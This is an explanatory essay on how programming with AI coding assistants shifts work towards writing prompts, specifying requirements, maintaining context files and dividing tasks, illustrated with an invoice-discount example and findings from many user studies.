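# Dividing work into prompts and deciding when to use AI: new programming skills and how they differ from writing code

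## From writing code to instructing an assistant

An AI coding assistant is a tool that helps write software using a language model, which is a program that continues or answers a piece of text. The first ones to reach ordinary programmers date from 2021, according to the statistics site Our World in Data. They completed the line or function a programmer had begun. Chat windows followed, in which the programmer asks for code and copies the answer. The newest form is the coding agent, which reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps by itself until it stops or someone stops it.

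Each successive kind of assistant can write a larger share of the code. The programmer's work shifts towards deciding what to hand over, describing it, choosing when to step in, and checking the model's code. Making one small change to a program by hand, and then with each kind of assistant, shows this shift.

### One change, made four ways

A small wholesaler has a program that prints invoices. The owner wants a new rule: orders over €500 get 10% off.

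A programmer who makes this change by hand opens the file that works out totals, finds the function that adds up the order lines, and types a condition. In doing so, the programmer has to answer questions that the owner never thought about. Choosing between `>` and `>=` decides whether an order of exactly €500 qualifies. The condition must name a variable, so the programmer has to choose the total before or after tax. The programmer also has to decide where to round to whole cents. The programmer then writes a test, a short piece of code that runs the function on a known order and checks the result (an order of €600 should come to €540 before tax). A version-control tool shows the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Finally, the programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code base, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it.

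Line completion speeds up typing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes how GitHub Copilot, the best-known tool of this kind, worked in August 2022. Whenever the programmer paused, Copilot sent part of the code to a language model and showed the model's continuation in grey. The programmer could accept it with one key, reject it by continuing to type, or use a shortcut to see alternatives, with three suggestions at most. To get code for the discount, the programmer types the comment `# 10% off orders over 500` below the line that computes the subtotal, and waits. That comment is a prompt, a written instruction to the assistant. A function name could also be a prompt. Some people in the study typed the opening keyword and a name, then paused to see what Copilot would suggest.

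Chat came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The programmer pastes the totals function into a window, describes the rule in a sentence or two, gets back a new version with an explanation, and copies the new code into the file. The model's context, the text it receives before answering, here consists of the pasted function, the request and any earlier messages. If a different file adds the tax and the programmer did not paste it, the answer will rest on a guess about the tax.

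Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) dates the rise of agents to late 2024 and early 2025. The programmer now writes an instruction such as "Give orders over €500 a 10% discount and add tests". The agent searches the project for the invoice code, edits it, writes tests, runs them, uses the error output to correct its edit, and runs the tests again. Its context includes the files it has opened and often a context file of the team's standing instructions, such as "all amounts are in cents". The programmer then receives a diff or a finished pull request. The new code contains either `>` or `>=`, which determines whether an order of exactly €500 gets the discount, even though nothing in the process required anyone to consider that case.

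### What a prompt leaves open

Programmers write code in formal languages, where every symbol has a fixed meaning. A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the machine, treats `>` the same way every time. English is less precise, and many different programs would satisfy the owner's sentence about orders over €500. In *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?*, Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues (2022) relay the computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a compiler maps a program onto a finite set of valid translations, while an infinite number of programs may satisfy a specification. Programmers are not especially good at writing precise requests. In an experiment by Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig that Sarkar and colleagues review, 31 programmers typed requests into a code generator, and 60% of the requests were too vague for a human expert to implement.

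Mozannar and colleagues describe a participant who had a table of correlations between the features of a dataset and wanted to find the most strongly correlated pair. The first prompt asked for "the indices of the max value excluding 1". Copilot suggested a line that returned the values instead of their positions, so the participant rejected it and reworded the prompt as "print the two features most correlated". The next suggestion returned positions, and the participant accepted it. But the accepted line looks up the largest value anywhere in the table, including the diagonal, where every value is 1 because each feature correlates perfectly with itself. Unless earlier code had blanked out the diagonal, the line would find each feature paired with itself. The words "excluding 1" had guarded against this, but the participant dropped them when rewording the prompt.

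The same prompt can also give different code on different days. Sarkar and colleagues note that the models of 2022 were not guaranteed to repeat an answer, even under identical settings, but that toolmakers could enforce consistency. A prompt therefore cannot replace the program. A team that keeps the sentence about discounts but throws away the code may get a different rounding rule when it runs the prompt again.

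Programmers who type the discount rule themselves have to choose an operator and a variable, but those who prompt for it can leave these choices to the assistant and may learn what it chose only from the diff or a customer's complaint. Programmers who skip these decisions may also understand the finished program less well.

### Search engine, compiler, colleague

People compare new tools with old ones. Sarkar and colleagues reviewed lab studies and programmers' accounts on blogs and the discussion site Hacker News, and tested three recurring comparisons.

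Instructing an assistant most closely resembles searching the web for code to reuse. Both start from a query in more or less plain language, both may return several candidates, and both require the programmer to judge the results and adapt one. But a web search also turns up explanations, arguments in the comments, videos and screenshots, and it usually shows where a snippet came from. The assistants of 2022 returned only text that fits in an editor, with no sign of its origin.

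In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) still saw that gap when they watched developers use ChatGPT and Copilot. One participant searched Google to confirm a link that ChatGPT had given correctly. Others left the chat for official documentation with pictures because written directions for setting up an access token did not tell them where on the screen to go. One of them said, "ChatGPT told me to 'add the token' but where exactly?"

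An assistant is like a compiler in that it translates a high-level description into lower-level code, so the programmer can forget some details, such as the exact syntax of a library call. This analogy has more serious flaws. Programmers rarely read a compiler's output because it is almost always a correct translation, but they have to know the target language well enough to check an assistant's code. A compiler also produces error messages that help programmers fix faulty source code, whereas in 2022 they had no comparable feedback on what was wrong with a prompt. Agents have only partly changed this. An agent runs the compiler and the tests and can act on their messages, but those messages concern the generated code. They don't show that "orders over €500" in a prompt has two readings, though an agent may ask which one is meant.

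Sarkar and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat prompting as the next level of abstraction above existing programming languages. Each language works at roughly one level, from machine instructions up to languages that hide most of the machinery, whereas a prompt can describe a whole application in three sentences or spell out an algorithm step by step. The programmer therefore has to work out which level suits the task.

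GitHub itself promoted the third comparison by marketing Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". In pair programming, two people share one screen. The driver types while the navigator thinks ahead about the design. With an assistant as driver, a lone programmer could in principle navigate all the time, but Sarkar and colleagues found that in practice the programmer repeatedly has to take over as driver to check individual statements. They also cite research that attributes the benefits of pairing less to the division of roles than to conversation, because partners have to justify their decisions aloud. Pairs also check email less, out of respect for each other's time. An assistant provides neither the conversation nor the social pressure to stay focused. Sarkar and colleagues also describe an experiment by Imai in which 21 participants produced more lines with Copilot than with a human partner,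 but later deleted more of them.

Later evidence complicates this a little. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared an assistant that waited for prompts with two versions that also acted without being asked. All three used the same pair-programming instructions, but participants rated the waiting version much more like a tool (5.67 on average, against 3.61 and 4.17 for the other two). So part of the feeling of partnership comes from whether the assistant takes the initiative. The ratings do not show that this feeling brings the benefits of talking with a partner. A system architect surveyed for *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) liked AI for "offering pair programming benefits without social pressure". That lack of social pressure is close to what Sarkar and colleagues count as a loss.

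### Dijkstra's objection

More than forty years before these tools worked, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that programming in natural language was a mistake. People had always complained that computers follow instructions literally, even when they contain obvious errors, and some hoped for machines that would take instructions in English. Dijkstra argued that communicating across an interface is also work, so a bad choice of interface can increase the work for both the human and the machine. He thought those who wanted to use English had wrongly assumed that the total amount of work was fixed, and that any work the machine took on would be spared the human.

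His deeper point was that formal notation rules out whole classes of nonsense that English allows, because a formal text has to obey a few simple rules. He thought people find their native language natural because it lets them easily make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". As evidence, he argued that Greek mathematics stalled because it stayed verbal, and that mathematics advanced again once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole had given it symbols. He guessed that if computers had accepted only English from the start, people would have needed a few thousand years to get back to a usable formal system.

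Dijkstra also suspected that such machines would be as hard to build as to use. They did take decades to build, but whether they are as hard to use depends on how people use them. Dijkstra had in mind an instruction that the machine simply executes. *Good Vibrations?* (2025) instead describes a conversation, in which people state what they want, look at what they get, and refine the request. The paper uses interviews and posts from Reddit and LinkedIn to study vibe coding, which means building software by prompting and running it, with little or no reading of the code. If the first version of the invoice program takes the discount off the total after tax, the programmer sees a wrong figure and tells the assistant.

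Tests can do more than conversation to settle what an instruction means. A test requiring that a €500 order still costs €500 fixes the meaning of "over" for this and every later version of the code, whether a person or an AI writes it.

This is a good reply, but a fair part of Dijkstra's argument still holds. Conversation removes only the ambiguities that somebody notices, and an order of exactly €500 may not turn up for months. A test does remove ambiguity, but it is code, so the programmer is still using a formal language as Dijkstra recommended, only in smaller amounts and in places they choose. Choosing those places well is hard. Sarkar and colleagues observe that stating what a program should do is often more difficult than stating how, and that testing has become a specialised career for this reason. When an agent writes the code and the tests from the same sentence, it can also make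 the same mistake in both. If it took "over" to include €500, its test will check for that reading and the code will pass.

### Where the time goes

In an early study, Mozannar and colleagues measured how programmers spend their time when they use an AI assistant. They gave 21 programmers from one large organisation a task of about 20 minutes with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, the participants watched a recording of their session and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, crafting a prompt or looking up documentation. Verifying suggestions took the most time, 22.4% on average, compared with 14% for writing new code. The activities that existed only because of Copilot (verifying suggestions, waiting for them, prompting, correcting suggestions, and accepting them to check later) took 51.5% of the time in total.

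Eleven of the 21 participants had never used the tool before, and nobody did the tasks without it, so we can't tell from the figures how they would otherwise have spent the time. The figures do show that checking had already become a large job when the assistant was still completing people's lines of code.

Developers wanted modest help from AI programming assistants in early 2023. *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2024) reports a January 2023 survey of 410 developers, found through GitHub projects connected with such tools. Among regular users, 86% named autocompletion as an important reason for using an assistant, and 50% named finding a possible solution. Copilot users reported writing a median of 30.5% of their code with its help.

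Wu and colleagues studied 76 developers, mostly recruited from university software engineering courses, as they worked on a 25-minute task in Python or Java. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant they liked, and most chose ChatGPT; the other fourteen worked without one. Each participant divided a recording of their session into intervals and labelled them. In the AI group, the share of intervals spent running code was about 10 percentage points higher than in the group without AI, the share spent reading was about 15 points lower, and the share involving a search engine was about 25 points lower. Participants often pasted in the generated code, ran it, and moved on if it worked, a habit that Wu and colleagues call "prompt-run-check". Some also reversed the usual order by having the assistant produce code first and thinking about the design once they had something concrete to look at.

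Of the 62 people in the assisted group, 32 finished every part of their task, while none of the 14 people working without AI did. But only ten of those 32 got every part right, so people who ran the code and moved on had missed errors, even though both tasks gave quick, visible results. The comparison between the groups is weak because Wu and colleagues put people who rarely or never used AI into the group without it, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

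Compared with the 2022 figures, these results suggest that programmers now check code more by running it and less by reading it. But the two studies used different tools, tasks and labels, and neither followed the same people over time.

Sergeyuk and colleagues followed developers over time using logs from JetBrains code editors. They selected 400 developers who used the JetBrains AI Assistant every month from April to October 2024 and 400 who never used it, then examined both groups' logs back to October 2022. The assistant combined code completion, chat and code generation, and the logs date from before agents became common.

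| Average change per developer, month on month | Assistant users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | no trend | −0.46 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

The first row shows that typing grew almost eight times as fast among assistant users as among non-users, which is surprising if assistants spare people typing. Users' deletions rose too. One explanation is that people produce more and throw more away as they rework generated code. Another is that developers with growing workloads were more likely to take up the assistant. These explanations can't be distinguished from the logs. The non-users may also have used AI, since nothing stopped them from keeping ChatGPT open in a browser.

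Programmers seem not to notice much of this. Sergeyuk and colleagues also surveyed 62 professionals, a different group from the one in the logs. In the survey, 82.3% said AI had made them more productive, and 56.5% said they spent less time coding. About half saw no change in how often they edited their code or switched between tasks.

A newer survey found bigger perceived changes, mostly in the work around the code, such as looking things up and thinking problems through. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to rate 26 activities and experiences with and without AI. The largest drop was in searching documentation and forums, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues observed. Respondents also reported using the debugger less, entering deep focus less often, feeling less control over the design, dividing problems into smaller parts less often, and keeping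 track less often of what their code was supposed to do. They rated only task switching higher with AI, which matches the increase in window switching in the JetBrains logs. Writing original code, refactoring, and finding and fixing bugs showed little or no difference.

### Adoption by 2026

Agents are now common at work. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of respondents used AI agents in their work and 14% did so daily. In a follow-up in late April 2026, those figures were 59% and 37%, though the sample was much smaller, at about 1,100 people. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that more than 49,000 developers took part in the first survey and that trust in AI tools was falling as their use rose.

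Neither group is a random sample. Our World in Data points out that respondents to the annual survey choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels, so frequent visitors are more likely to answer. The question about agents also covered work of any kind, "development or otherwise", so the results overstate the use of coding agents. The share of respondents who used no AI tools rose from 14% to 21% while the use of agents almost doubled, which suggests that the two samples drew on different populations. The use of agents almost certainly grew, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

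Most of these people closely control their agents. In the April survey, 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely by itself, 60% blocked it from making system changes without approval, and 69% worked with a single agent. Among full-stack developers, who work on both the user interface and the server side of an application, 40% used agents every day.

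## What a prompt must contain and how detailed it should be

A prompt can be too vague or too detailed. "Give big orders a discount" leaves the assistant to decide what counts as big, how large the discount is and how it affects tax. A prompt that specifies everything down to variable names can take as long to write as the code, and the programmer still has to check the result. A participant in *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay, 2025) said that you might have to sit and explain an algorithm when it "might just be easier to type it out yourself".

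How much detail a prompt needs depends on what the assistant can work out without help. Early assistants had access to little of the project and could misinterpret ordinary phrasing, so users had to word their prompts carefully. Agents can read the whole project, but the prompt still needs to include any relevant information that nobody has written down.

### Finding words the model can act on

Sarkar and colleagues used the term "abstraction matching" for the difficulty of pitching a request at the right level. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who knows what they want and has to choose, from countless ways of saying it, one that the system will reliably turn into the right program. Vocabulary matters as well as detail. When Liu and colleagues asked Codex, an early OpenAI model for generating code (not the later coding agent of the same name),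 for "the first item" in a list, it returned the first item. When they asked for "the item in position 1", it returned the second, because Python counts from zero.

Liu and colleagues tried to teach people how to word requests by showing them their own requests in a form the model could handle. They built an Excel add-in in which the user typed a request, Codex wrote Python code, and the result appeared in the spreadsheet. A separate program translated the code, which users never saw, back into short English steps that they could edit and resubmit.

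Their worked example uses a table of astronauts, with each person's total hours in space and a list of their missions. The user asks the system to "calculate average mission length", and some cells come back empty. The steps show that the code counted missions by counting occurrences of "STS", which appears in the names of Space Shuttle flights but not in "Apollo 11". The user changes that step to count the commas in the list and add one.

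Liu and colleagues gave this version to 12 people and gave another 12 a version with general advice, such as describing the task in steps and stating the type of result they expected. Everyone solved all three tasks. The group that saw the translated steps took slightly longer (33 minutes on average against 28) and needed more attempts on the third task (4.5 against 2.4), but neither difference was statistically significant.

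The groups differed in how they recovered from wrong answers. People who saw the steps could tell when an answer was partly right, and moved on to the next part of the problem 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. Those without the steps more often tried phrasing their request like code. In interviews, people who had seen the steps said they better understood what the system could do and how to talk to it. Everyone finished, so the tasks may have been too easy to show whether this understanding also improves results.

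Some current agents offer something similar by showing a plan before they edit any files. OpenCode, the agent used in *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026), has a mode for this. A plan is a weaker check than Liu and colleagues' steps, which a program derived from the finished code, because an agent may depart from its plan when it writes the code.

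### What goes into a prompt

The table sorts the contents of a prompt, using the wholesaler's invoice program as the example. The last column shows how much of each item a coding agent could work out without being told.

| Content | Example | Could an agent find it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Orders over €500 get 10% off | No |
| Behaviour wanted | The discount has its own line on the invoice | Partly, from similar features |
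| Constraints | Add no new libraries | Only if the project states them |
| Pointers to files | `totals.py` works out the totals | Usually, by searching |
| Examples | An order of €600 comes to €540 before tax | Only if a test already covers the case |
| Error output | The message from a failed test | Usually, by running the code |
| Unwritten knowledge | A customer's accountant rejects reprints that differ from the original | No |

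In a chat window, a prompt had to include pointers to the relevant code and any error output. Including them still saves an agent some searching. With either tool, a person has to supply the goal and any relevant knowledge that isn't written down.

Eibl and colleagues examined what people put in their prompts when they ask for a whole program. They gave eight graduate students and eight professional developers three tasks each, all of which involved creating or editing a small code base. Half used GitHub Copilot and half used GPT-Engineer, an early tool for generating whole projects, running on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. Participants wrote one prompt for each task and then judged the code.

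Of the 48 prompts, 47 stated what the program should do, 23 described its screen, 15 gave constraints, 9 covered error handling, and only 3 contained an example that could serve as a test. Some omissions were accidental. In 20 of the 48 tasks, the participant left out a requirement they had said aloud before writing the prompt, and 13 of the 16 participants did this at least once. One participant realised afterwards that the prompt should have included an instruction to keep checking for the user's input.

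Eibl and colleagues rated each prompt's level of detail and found almost no correlation with people's satisfaction with the code, which averaged 2.8 out of 5. Satisfaction was lower when prompts gave guidance on implementation, such as which function to call (a correlation of −0.37). People may have given such guidance on harder tasks, where the tools did worse anyway. The tools also often omitted files or left functions empty, which no prompt could reliably prevent. So the study is better evidence of what people forget to write than of how much detail a current agent needs.

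### Refining a request as you go

Eibl and colleagues allowed participants only one prompt per task and didn't let them use GPT-Engineer's clarifying questions. At work, people can send another message. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 11,579 chat sessions that 899 developers had saved in public GitHub projects. The developers had used Cursor or GitHub Copilot inside a code editor between September 2024 and March 2026. Tang and colleagues used a language model to label the purpose of each of the 74,998 messages and checked a sample by hand.

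Only 5.9% of the messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked for changes to existing or half-finished code. In 7.2%, the developer told the assistant that its code ran but didn't do what they wanted. Opening messages averaged 1,003 characters and later ones 499. A third of all messages had 50 characters or fewer, a typical example being "Nope, still gray". Tang and colleagues conclude that developers specify what they want gradually, working it out during the conversation.

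The percentages overstate this a little. One feature request can lead to ten small adjustments however carefully the developer wrote it, so requests for new features will always make up a small share of messages. More than half of the sessions had three messages or fewer. Some complaints were about instructions the assistant already had but didn't follow. Two thirds of the projects had a single contributor, and the sample leaves out agents that run in a terminal, such as Claude Code. The general picture is still convincing because even among opening messages, only 15.9% asked for something new, though many developers were continuing earlier work in a fresh chat.

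Whether a missing detail is a failure to specify depends on why it was missing. One developer wrote, "I added a course_name field on the backend", and asked the assistant to update the rest of the program to match. No earlier prompt could have included that. People also discover what they want by looking at a working version, so writing a longer first prompt would mean guessing. The wholesaler, for example, may not know whether a discount line makes the invoice too crowded until they see it printed.

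The participants who said a requirement aloud and then left it out of the prompt already knew the requirement. Leaving it out gave them a worse result, and in a conversation they would have needed another round of prompting.

Refinement also can't fix a mistake that nobody notices, such as the wrong price for an order of exactly €500. Missing error handling is just as easy to overlook if you run a program once and nothing goes wrong. Of Eibl and colleagues' 48 prompts, 39 didn't mention error handling. It seems sensible to specify how the program should handle money, stored data and security in the first message, and to leave appearance and layout for later ones.

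Some developers try to get both benefits by asking the assistant to write a planning document and then work from it. Tang and colleagues found that 6.9% of messages requested documentation of some kind, including such plans. They warn that a plan generated from a vague prompt gives the developer more to check, since the plan has to match what the developer wants and the code has to match the plan.

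### How agents fill the gaps

When a prompt leaves a choice open, a coding agent usually copies the code nearest to its task. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small web service for managing tasks and projects. They asked agents running on four Anthropic and OpenAI models, the newest being gpt-6-sol, to add a feature such as looking up a single task. The request left a minor decision open, such as whether to return the task's identifier as the number 1 or the text "1", and hidden tests accepted either choice.

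With no similar code to copy, the agents chose the same simple option in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing features used the opposite, less obvious option, the agents did too, again in 359 of 360 runs. The prompt in this second test also told them to follow the project's conventions, which probably explains part of the result. But they interpreted those conventions narrowly. They adopted the less obvious option in 347 of 360 runs when the three files that dealt with tasks used it, but in only 13 when just the three files that dealt with projects did.

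Zhu and colleagues then tried to get agents to depart from the existing code, using two of the decisions and two of the models. Without guidance, the agents did so in none of 60 runs. A snippet of code showing the new way worked in 38 of 60 runs. A written rule that named the new way and gave it precedence over the existing code worked in 59 of 60.

A programmer can therefore leave out of the prompt whatever the neighbouring code already gets right, but should state where the new code has to differ. Tests may not catch code that ignores the desired option. Of the 240 runs that compared these forms of guidance, 238 produced code that passed, including the runs that ignored that option.

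### One feature, three prompts

Suppose the wholesaler's program stores amounts in cents, adds up each order in a function called `order_total`, and prints shipping on its own line. A vague prompt for the new discount would be:

> Give big orders a discount.

The agent has to ask what this means or invent a threshold and a rate. Nothing in the project can supply them. An over-specified prompt goes to the other extreme:

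> In `order_total`, after the loop, check whether `subtotal` is greater than 50000. If so, set `discount` to `subtotal` times 10, integer-divided by 100, then set `subtotal` to `subtotal` minus `discount`. Leave the tax line below as it is.

This is a spoken version of three lines of code:

```
if subtotal > 50000:
    discount = subtotal * 10 // 100
    subtotal = subtotal - discount
```

Typing the code would have been quicker than writing the prompt. The prompt also determines how the discount is rounded, which its writer may not have noticed. Integer division drops fractions of a cent, so an order of €500.05, for which 10% is €50.005, gets €50.00 off. Despite its detail, the prompt doesn't cover what the customer sees on the invoice or what happens when someone reprints an old one.

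A workable prompt describes the invoice and leaves the code to the agent. Each sentence settles something:

| Sentence in the prompt | Decision it settles |
|---|---|
| Take 10% off orders over €500. | The threshold and the rate |
| Use the total before tax, and charge tax on the reduced amount. | Which total to compare, and how the discount affects tax |
| An order of exactly €500 gets no discount. | `>` or `>=` |
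| Round the discount to the nearest cent, half a cent upwards. | An order of €500.05 gets €50.01 off |
| Show it on its own line, like shipping. | The layout, with existing code to copy |
| Reprints of old invoices must not change. | Whether the rule applies to past orders |
| Add tests in which €500.00 stays the same, €500.05 becomes €450.04 and €600.00 becomes €540.00, all before tax. | How to check the threshold, rate and rounding, now and after later changes |

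This prompt is nearly twice as long as the over-specified one but mentions no variables. The owner could read it and object to any line. The sentence about layout could wait until someone has seen a printed invoice, but delaying the one about reprints is risky, because the person testing the new discount has no reason to reprint an invoice from last year.

### Instructions for every task

The prompt in the table leaves out the fact that the program stores amounts in cents. That belongs with the team's standing instructions in the context file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. More than 60,000 public projects have one, according to the `AGENTS.md` website.

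*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,303 of these files. A typical file had between 300 and 550 words, depending on the tool. In a sample of 332 that the researchers read closely, 75.9% explained how to run tests, 70.8% gave implementation details such as coding style, and 68.1% described the architecture. Only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% covered performance. Error handling was also rare in Eibl and colleagues' prompts, so people seem to leave out similar things whether they are writing for one task or for all of them.

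Developers revise these files often. Between 59% and 67% of the files, depending on the tool, had changed more than once, typically one to three days apart. Most changes added a few lines, and the median change removed fewer than 15 words, so the files tend to grow.

### Whether context files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on real tasks from open-source projects, with and without a context file. The agents ran on 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. 300 of the tasks came from well-known projects, and 138 came from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written context files.

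Agent-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set of tasks and 2% on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. Each of these changes could have been due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised the cost of the work by 20% to 23%, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files did affect how the agents worked. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which explains the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

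*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports savings from a smaller experiment, in which OpenAI's Codex agent, running on gpt-5.2-codex, repeated 124 changes from ten projects. With the context file, the median running time was 28.6% lower and the agent produced 16.6% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The researchers didn't test whether the code was correct. They also chose only projects whose files covered conventions, architecture and the purpose of the project, and only changes of up to 100 lines. Either choice could explain why their results differ from those of Gloaguen and colleagues, who found extra costs.

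Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks and found that context files had no clear effect on correctness for either agent, though the experiment was so small that it could easily have missed a large effect. Khatri also examined attempts that had nearly succeeded. The agents had mostly chosen a poor design or introduced a bug, which a fact about the project would not have prevented. Context files did seem to save time in one project, where the file included a warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this result is based on only five tasks.

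Adding more kinds of information doesn't reliably help either. Polandra and colleagues asked agents to rebuild five small Python libraries from a context file alone, and tried all 31 combinations of five types of instruction, such as an overview, descriptions of functions and advice on testing. Including all five types did not reliably produce better code. With GPT-5.4, about 13% of the rebuilt libraries passed all the original tests. Few teams would use a context file this way, but the result shows how much a written description of a program can leave out.

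These experiments mostly measure whether an agent can complete a task that someone has already described well. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model write a precise description of each of their 138 new tasks, averaging about 210 words. A context file can add little to a description like that, but it can help more when the prompt is one line long and the project has a convention the agent wouldn't guess. Zhu and colleagues tested such a case in four open-source projects, where agents were supposed to format a response differently from the way the existing code did. Agents did this in none of 120 runs without a rule in the context file, and with the rule they produced working code in the new format in 117 of 120.

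Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now, and limiting handwritten ones to instructions that the project's ordinary documentation doesn't contain. By that standard, the file should include the rule about cents but not a description of the folders. Teams should also delete rules that no longer apply, since agents tend to follow whatever the file contains. Few teams seem to delete much, judging by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' figures. Nobody yet knows how keeping old rules affects the code, but Voria, Cannavale and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, plan to compare changes in context files with the quality of the code agents write afterwards.

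## Dividing a task into prompts

The wholesaler's discount is a small enough change to fit in one prompt. A programmer can also give the assistant a bigger task in one prompt, which is called one-shot delegation. In stepwise delegation, the programmer instead gives the assistant one part at a time and checks each result before giving it the next. This depends on decomposition, which means dividing a task into parts that can be assigned, done and checked separately.

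Programmers have long divided programs into parts, mainly to make the finished code easier to change. They divide work for an AI assistant for a different purpose, so they often split it in different places.

### Modules and pieces of work

The classic advice on dividing a program comes from David Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compared two designs for a small program that builds an index. One design had a module for each processing step, such as reading the lines, sorting them and printing them. These modules relied on how the program stored the lines, so a new storage format meant changing nearly all of them. In the other design, each module hid a decision that was likely to change, such as the storage format, and offered the other modules a few functions to call. A new format then affected only one module.

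A programmer writing prompts needs to divide the task into pieces that they can describe and check, and that the assistant can complete. Unlike a module, which may have to make sense for years, each piece only has to make sense until somebody has checked it.

Suppose the wholesaler now wants each customer to have their own threshold and rate, which the sales staff can edit. Reprints of old invoices must still match the originals. Following Parnas, the programmer would put the rates behind a single function, `discount_for`, so that no other code depends on where the rates are stored. The work might divide into these prompts:

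| Piece of work | How to check it | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Write a script that reprints last year's invoices and compares them with the saved originals | Change one saved invoice and see whether the script reports it | Nothing in the finished program |
| Write `discount_for`, with tests | Three sample customers get the right discounts | The new discount module |
| Save the discount with every order, including old ones | The script finds no differences | Database, order entry, totals |
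| Use `discount_for` for new orders | A €600 order gets that customer's rate, and the script still finds no differences | Order entry |
| Add a screen for editing the rates | Change a rate and enter an order | User interface, discount module |

The two ways of dividing give the same result for `discount_for`, which is one module and one prompt. They differ for saved discounts, which involve three parts of the program, because the reprint check only works once the program can save a discount, load it and use it in a total. The comparison script is a useful piece of work that doesn't belong to any module. A module can also be too large for one prompt. A tax module hides a single decision, how to work out tax, but might need separate prompts for exports, reduced rates and refunds.

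A programmer who thinks only about prompts can end up with the design Parnas warned against. If they ask first for code to read the data, then for code to do the calculations, and then for code to print the results, each piece is easy to check, but all three may depend on the same storage format.

### From requirements to programming tasks

Companies usually record what they want from their software as requirements, such as "a sales manager can set a discount for each customer". Pasting these straight into an AI assistant would save a lot of work. For *From Requirements to Code*, Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners at 14 companies between November 2024 and February 2025 to find out whether people do this. Most used a chat window, some alongside an assistant in their code editor.

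Several of the 18 participants in Ullrich and colleagues' study had pasted requirements into an AI tool and thrown the results away. One had asked ChatGPT for a command interface for a multimeter, a requirement copied directly from a catalogue, and had never got anything ready to use. Twelve participants described first dividing requirements into smaller units, which the researchers call programming tasks. These include technical decisions that the requirements don't specify, such as which function to call or how to connect to the database.

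A developer at a large company described a written process for this. The product owner writes a user story, the developers add a technical specification, and single points from the specification become prompts, for example what happens when a user enters invalid data. Others divide the task in their heads. A software architect said that people had always implemented requirements this way and that it happens "subconsciously". If so, experienced programmers already know how to divide a task but may have little practice at putting the parts into words.

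Interviewees disagreed on how small the parts of a task should be. A team lead said that ChatGPT's suggestions improved as the tasks got smaller and the descriptions more precise. A developer objected that anyone who has to think through every detail for the prompt no longer needs the AI. People who mostly accept line completions think in much smaller units than people who generate as much code as they can. Ullrich and colleagues leave the question of the best size open.

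They found their interviewees through their own network and relied mainly on what people said they did. The interviews also date from before agents were common. Three interviewees already thought the model could divide up the requirement itself, and a person would then edit the list and have the model implement the items one by one.

### One prompt or several

The main evidence for stepwise delegation comes from *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of 19 Microsoft developers. The developers chose open issues (unresolved bug reports and feature requests) in open-source projects to which nearly all of them had recently contributed. They used the agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in early 2025. They thought aloud during sessions of about an hour, and the researchers asked them to use the agent for everything except small manual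 changes.

The participants sent 269 prompts while working on 33 issues. Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as solved if the participant was satisfied enough to submit the patch, or would have been after some configuration or testing that didn't fit in the session. The participants solved 16 issues by that standard. They dropped four others for outside reasons, such as doubts that the issue was valid. Excluding those four, the success rate was 55%.

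Ten of the 17 participants who worked on GitHub issues gave the agent the entire issue description and asked for a solution. The others divided the issue into parts and prompted for one part at a time.

| What the participant did | Share of issues solved |
|---|---|
| Gave the agent one part at a time | 83% |
| Gave the agent the whole issue | 38% |
| Supplied expert knowledge | 64% (14 of 22) |
| Supplied none | 29% (2 of 7) |
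| Wrote some of the code by hand | 79% (11 of 14) |
| Wrote none | 33% (5 of 15) |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 53% (10 of 19) |
| Did neither by hand | 60% (6 of 10) |

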